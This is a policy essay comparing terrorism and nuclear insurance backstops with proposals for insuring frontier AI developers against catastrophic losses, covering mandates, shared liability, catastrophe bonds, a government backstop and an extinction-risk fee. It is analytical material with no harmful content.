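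TRIA gives insurers little reason to encourage precautions. It charges them nothing in advance, and they earned an estimated $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025 while the program never paid a claim. An insurer that includes terrorism cover for free doesn't reward customers for improving their security. Insurers charge far more for terrorism-only policies, which high-risk businesses tend to buy, but much of that risk comes from a building's location, which its owner can't easily change.

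It is also unclear how much anyone would gain from more security. Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani pointed out in 2005 that guarding one building may send the attacker to another. An AI developer's safeguards can likewise send criminals to a rival's model, but precautions against the developer's own system escaping control do not shift the danger to anyone else.

### Britain charges for its guarantee

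Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after an Irish Republican Army bomb at the Baltic Exchange in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. The insurers that jointly own Pool Re keep part of each loss and pass the rest to it, along with premiums that have traditionally been higher in central London than in the countryside. Pool Re pays claims from the fund it has built up, and the government has promised to lend it whatever more it needs.

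Pool Re pays the government for that promise, and under a 2015 agreement the payment was about half of Pool Re's premium income. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims, mostly for bombings in the 1990s, without needing the government's money. It has also offered discounts to businesses that assess and improve their security.

Charging in advance means that the people who benefit from the guarantee pay for it even if no attack happens. After a small attack, the US government eventually recovers its money under TRIA too, but from all commercial policyholders, whatever their risk. Pool Re can charge more where the risk is greater. It also covers chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, which TRIA lets American insurers exclude where state law allows. Those exclusions would leave many American businesses without cover if terrorists used AI to make a pathogen.

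### Merck and the meaning of war

In June 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on the computers it infected. It spread worldwide and disabled about 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. Merck had property insurance that covered damage to data, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

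Merck had no part in the conflict, and a New Jersey court ruled in its favor in 2021, holding that the exclusion was meant for traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in 2023. By the time the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case, Merck had waited six and a half years to find out whether its insurance applied.

TRIA would probably not have helped Merck, because the attackers were trying to harm Ukraine, not to coerce Americans. If the insurers had won their argument that the attack was too much like war, Merck could have been left with no private cover and no claim on the federal program.

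Many AI disasters would fail TRIA's test too. Criminals who used a model to shut down a power grid for ransom would have no political aim. If thousands of faulty AI purchasing agents froze an industry's payments, there might be no attacker. In a comment to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that terrorism probably causes only a fraction of the losses that companies buy cyber insurance to cover, and proposed a separate federal reinsurance program (FDD, 2026).

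A backstop can exclude obvious victims if it defines covered losses too narrowly. After terrorists attacked London Bridge and Borough Market in 2017, police closed the area, and many businesses lost income without suffering any physical damage. The law covered interruptions only if they followed physical damage, so Pool Re could not cover such losses until Parliament changed the rules in 2019. An AI program would need to specify whether it covered lost income, attacks by foreign governments and accidents. Someone would also have to decide quickly whether AI had caused the loss, which is much harder to establish than a release of radiation.

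### What would be different for AI

The United States has 94 operating reactors, each with a federal license and a fixed location. An accident at one doesn't cause a meltdown in another state, so the owners of dozens of undamaged reactors should be able to help pay for the damage. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, and one model may be running inside thousands of businesses when a fault appears. Far fewer companies would have to share the loss, possibly while customers were abandoning all of them. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are on other people's computers, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor.

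The two American programs also protect different people. TRIA mostly protects the owners of damaged property, who did nothing to cause the attack. Price-Anderson protects the companies that run the reactors, so a mistake in the program's design can directly weaken their incentive to prevent accidents. A program like TRIA would suit hospitals and manufacturers that can't get insurance for failures of a model they didn't build, and it could leave their insurers free to sue the developer. A liability limit like Price-Anderson's would protect the developer.

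The best argument for a backstop is that the public will probably pay for much of the damage from the worst disaster anyway. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for taking less care because one expects a rescue. If a rescue is likely, the government may as well agree to it beforehand, when it can still charge for the promise and demand precautions. A backstop could also bring insurers into a market they would otherwise avoid, and victims would have a fund to claim from without waiting for years of litigation.

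The objection to a government backstop is that the public takes on the losses that liability was supposed to make developers consider. In 1957 no utility could have paid for a $7 billion accident. But Anthropic may have had up to $200 billion after its IPO, so a liability limit like the nuclear industry's would excuse it from damages it could afford. Such protection is also hard to withdraw, and Congress has already extended the authority to cover new reactors under Price-Anderson through 2065.

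The case for a backstop is therefore much stronger for businesses that use AI than for frontier developers. If Congress did limit developers' liability, the history of nuclear power suggests that it should also license them. The other owners of Peach Bottom had strong financial reasons to want the plant run properly, but it kept operating until a regulator shut it down.

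## Proposals for compulsory insurance and shared liability

A developer has little reason to insure against a loss too large for it to pay. Suppose a developer with $10 billion causes a $50 billion loss. It goes bankrupt with or without a $2 billion insurance policy. The payout goes to the victims, so shareholders gain nothing from the premiums. Several proposals would therefore use the law to arrange funding in advance from insurers, rival developers, investors or the state.

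Most of these proposals depend on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told a group advising California's governor that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the companies are also liable. An insurer has little reason to inspect customers who rarely lose in court, because it has few claims to pay.

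### Insurance that developers must buy

Weil (2024) proposes that the minimum cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, presents compulsory insurance as an alternative to independent verification organizations. He expects developers to shop for lenient verifiers, as securities issuers shopped for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims. Each policy would cover everything the developer did, usually for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or built a model with capabilities beyond those already evaluated.

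Weil says the government would need no AI expertise, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. That is too optimistic if the minimum depends on a model's capabilities, because someone has to decide how dangerous each model is. CSIS responds to his criticism of verifiers by saying that verifiers would need a public license, and that Connecticut and Ohio would bar their staff from owning shares in the developers they check. An insurer could also rely on a verifier's report while still risking its own money.

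Trout is more concerned with the kind of insurer that a mandate would create. A broad mandate might require many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of coverage each, from any insurer and with the usual exclusions. Trout expects insurers to compete for this business on price and wait to see what claims come in. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, and the policies would exclude catastrophes, so the mandate would do little to prevent them.

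Trout would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to buy at least $2 billion of cover against specific catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Insurers would need a high financial rating, and developers could not meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell several hundred million dollars of this cover, for premiums of 6–10% of the limit, but expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million.

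The mandate would therefore require coverage that nobody sells. Trout would use this gap to push developers into forming a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers, which could borrow their engineers and return any surplus to them. If they couldn't agree on one, the government would force the insurance industry to cover them jointly, at higher prices. Either way, a single insurer would probably serve the whole market and could pay for safety research without competitors benefiting from it.

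An earlier version of the plan, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), would make the developer strictly liable, protect every other company from suits over the same catastrophe, and cap the developer's total liability. Trout suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care. But if a model is dangerous enough, society may be better off if its developer does scale back.

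### Rivals, investors and taxpayers

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, if a frontier developer cannot pay for all the harm it is responsible for, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. A formula would set their shares using measures of risk such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman borrows the idea from state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails. The other developers could also start paying once liability reaches a fixed sum, to keep a valuable developer out of bankruptcy, and that developer might have to repay them over time.

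Friedman's proposal goes further than the model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026). The bill would make every frontier developer in an AI model's chain of development jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full award from any of them. Friedman would also charge developers that had nothing to do with the model.

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose using catastrophe bonds to raise money from investors. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets while the developer pays them interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money goes toward the damage and the investors lose it. The trigger for payment could be a court award, a measurable event or total AI losses across the industry. A court award is an accurate trigger but a slow one, so Reti and Weil suggest that a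 measurable event could move the money into escrow until a court confirms liability.

The catastrophe bond proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want another 8–12%, four to six times the expected loss, for bearing the risk. The bonds would therefore pay 10–14% interest. If five developers paid $10 million each a year, their $50 million would support about $350–500 million of bonds. The market might grow to $3–5 billion within years. Covering a $50 billion loss in full would cost the industry $5–7 billion a year. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and that someone still has to do the expensive work of assessing the risk.

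CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but put it into effect in stages, after collecting data on AI incidents and finding out which losses insurers won't cover. The government would pay only after private insurance and an industry-funded pool had run out. The statute would define which foundation model failures qualified, how large the losses had to be and who certified them. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance proved sufficient. The government would make no direct payments in that case, but its promise to cover losses could still make developers less careful.

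Trout and colleagues sketched a layered scheme for AI in July 2026, but without the amounts CSIS attributes to them: roughly $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In their report, $500 million is the first layer of the nuclear scheme, and the low tens of billions is their estimate of the largest catastrophe that private markets could bear. They label the proportions in their diagram for AI as illustrative.

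In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government insure developers directly. Anyone training a model above a computing threshold would have to pay a fee for each training run, and the government would promise to cover disasters that private insurers can't.

| Design | Who must take part | What triggers payment | Who pays, in order | What sets the price | What remains uncovered |
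|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's requirement | Frontier developers | The developer's liability | Insurer, developer | Insurer's assessment | Losses above the policy and the developer's assets |
| Trout's narrow mandate | A few frontier developers | Liability for named catastrophes | Mutual or joint insurer, developer | Insurer's assessment | Losses above the policy and the developer's assets |
| Friedman's shared liability | All frontier developers | A liable developer's insolvency, or a fixed sum | Developer, rivals | A formula for riskiness | Losses above the industry's assets |
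| Reti and Weil's bonds | Volunteers, unless a regulator requires it | A court award, measured event or industry total | Investors | An index of safety practices | Losses above the bonds |
| CSIS's backstop | Still undecided | A certified failure of a foundation model | Insurers, industry, government | Still undecided | Failures outside the definition |
| Trout's state indemnity | Developers above a computing threshold | Disasters that private insurers can't cover | Government | A survey of experts | Disasters that leave nobody to pay |

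### One $50 billion loss

Suppose a court holds the developer with $10 billion liable for the whole $50 billion loss. The table below shows who would pay under three of the designs. For the backstop, it uses CSIS's figures, with a $20 billion pool funded equally by ten developers, and assumes that the developer owes nothing more.

| Who pays | Narrow mandate | Shared liability | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
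| Insurers or the mutual | $2 billion | $0 | $0.5 billion |
| The responsible developer | $10 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| The other nine developers | $0 | $40 billion | $18 billion |
| The government | $0 | $0 | $29.5 billion |
| Victims | $38 billion | $0 | $0 |

The backstop is the most reliable way to compensate victims, but it gives the developer the least reason to prevent the loss. Suppose a $50 million precaution would lower the chance of this disaster by one percentage point. Under the backstop, the developer would save $20 million in expected pool payments and perhaps $5 million in premiums, so it would not take the precaution. The government would save $295 million in expected payments, so it should require the precaution. It could also keep the right to recover its payments from the developer, which still has $8 billion.

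Under the other two designs, the developer stands to lose its entire $10 billion, so the precaution saves it $100 million, enough that the developer buys it. The narrow mandate adds at most $20 million to that saving, through lower premiums. The case for the narrow mandate therefore depends much more on what a specialized insurer could discover and demand than on the money it would provide.

Under shared liability, victims recover all their losses only if each of the other nine developers can raise about $4.4 billion just after a disaster that may have hurt the whole industry. Only one design in the table, an unlimited government promise to pay, could cover the losses from another pandemic.

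### Setting a price without losses

The usual objection to all these plans is that nobody has the data to set a price. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to price a particular company's risk. Weil replies that insurers can start from a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer deploys it, and charge more when the risk is unclear. Developers could then lower their premiums by making their systems easier to evaluate.

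Trout adds that an insurer can require a safeguard without calculating its value. Even crude premiums based on a developer's size would rise as the developer did more, although they wouldn't reward care. These replies work reasonably well for losses that the insurer can pay. Weil concedes that for larger losses the insurer is judgment-proof too, and has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He proposes requiring insurers to publish their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones.

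Trout would set the price of the state indemnity by surveying experts, including the developers. Each respondent would estimate the risk and predict the others' answers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would then reward answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of respondents put the chance of a disaster at 1%, and respondents had predicted that only 10% would, that answer scores the logarithm of 30 ÷ 10. Respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect almost everyone else to be honest and have nothing to gain beyond their score.

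Developers could gain by underestimating the risk, because a low estimate reduces their fees. Trout would ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, fine collusion and require that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But a developer could then exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. The method also rewards experts for answering honestly, but their honest estimates could still be wrong. The survey would ask about models trained with a given amount of computing power, so the fee, like one set by Friedman's formula, might depend much more on a model's size than on its developer's care.

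### Rivals who inspect or collude

Shared liability gives developers a good reason to watch each other. In the $50 billion example, the precaution would lower each rival's expected bill by about $44 million. Friedman expects rivals to share safety tools and agree on standards and audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption so they could do so without fear of prosecution.

The same developers would also share an interest in defeating the victims' lawsuits. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does, so developers could protect themselves by all agreeing to take few precautions. Trout recognizes that a single insurer would have the same incentive to keep standards low, and recommends strict liability to remove that incentive. Regulators could also limit the premiums that a monopoly insurer charged.

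Friedman points out that large law firms compete for clients but still insure one another through mutuals. AI developers in a mutual would have to show each other far more valuable secrets than law firms do. The reactor owners who inspected each other's plants had a regulator's backing and rarely competed for customers at the time. An antitrust exemption would be safer if it required the developers to show a regulator their agreements.

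Insurers might lobby to limit developers' liability, since they would pay the claims. Trout replies that plaintiffs' lawyers lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced them. This history is less reassuring about a mutual insurer, because its owners would be some of the richest companies in the world and could lobby together through it.

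### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

If annual premiums were 6–10% of the coverage limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, more than Mistral or Cohere earned according to the figures Trout used. Trout replies that the mandate would apply only to frontier developers, and that smaller ones could be allowed to carry less cover. Barring captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would also help smaller developers, because the largest companies would have to join the same insurer instead of leaving the others without one. But exempting small developers could move dangerous work to companies with little to lose. Under shared liability, a poorly funded newcomer would threaten its richer rivals, because they could have to pay for harm it caused, and they might use safety agreements to keep it out of the market.

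Annual insurance is poorly suited to models with published weights, because a developer could buy a policy, publish the weights and then let the policy lapse. Weil proposes that the insurer reassess the risk at release, but a legislature would also need to require cover for later years, perhaps for the five years that the developer would be liable under the Future of Life Institute's bill.

Insurance requirements in shipping suggest a way to reach some foreign developers. CSIS notes that nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted. Congress could similarly forbid American cloud companies to host uninsured models. That would affect a Chinese developer's business customers, but not a criminal who had downloaded the weights. Congress would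 also have to decide whether American developers should help pay for a catastrophe caused by a foreign developer they could not inspect.

### Why a premium against extinction is a tax

Insurance pays people who have suffered a loss, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. A private insurer could therefore promise any sum against extinction without ever facing a claim. Unless the law kept premiums up, competition would push them toward zero, and the insurance would give the developer no added reason to be careful.

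Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't pay damages for extinction either, and describes the indemnity fee as a Pigouvian tax, a tax on an activity for the harm it does to others. For Weil's example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the fee would be $80 billion. A developer that convinced the experts it had halved the risk would save $40 billion. An insurer has to keep reserves for claims, but the government could spend the fee immediately without weakening the developer's incentive to reduce the risk.

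Trout would spend some of it on safety research by matching developers' contributions. Under the proposed formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that several developers want but none would fund alone.

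How well the tax works depends on how accurately the chance of extinction is estimated. If the chance were one in a billion, the fee would be $80 million, which a large developer could easily afford. At one in a million, the fee would stop almost every training run. Trout and colleagues agree that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that covering related disasters may help to control the risk. Weil similarly argues that secure model weights, strong containment and close monitoring would reduce both insurable losses and the worst ones.

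### No mandate yet

As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have passed or introduced a bill requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. The nearest opportunity to add such a requirement in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and Weil says an amendment would be enough to require insurance as well.

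Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). An insurance mandate would be a new rule, though supporters could present it as a way to make existing liability law work.

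Europe came closer in 2020, when the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission left this requirement out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed two years later. Legislatures have been more willing to require insurance for driverless cars. California requires companies testing them to show that they can pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. Trout's mandate would not let frontier developers self-insure.
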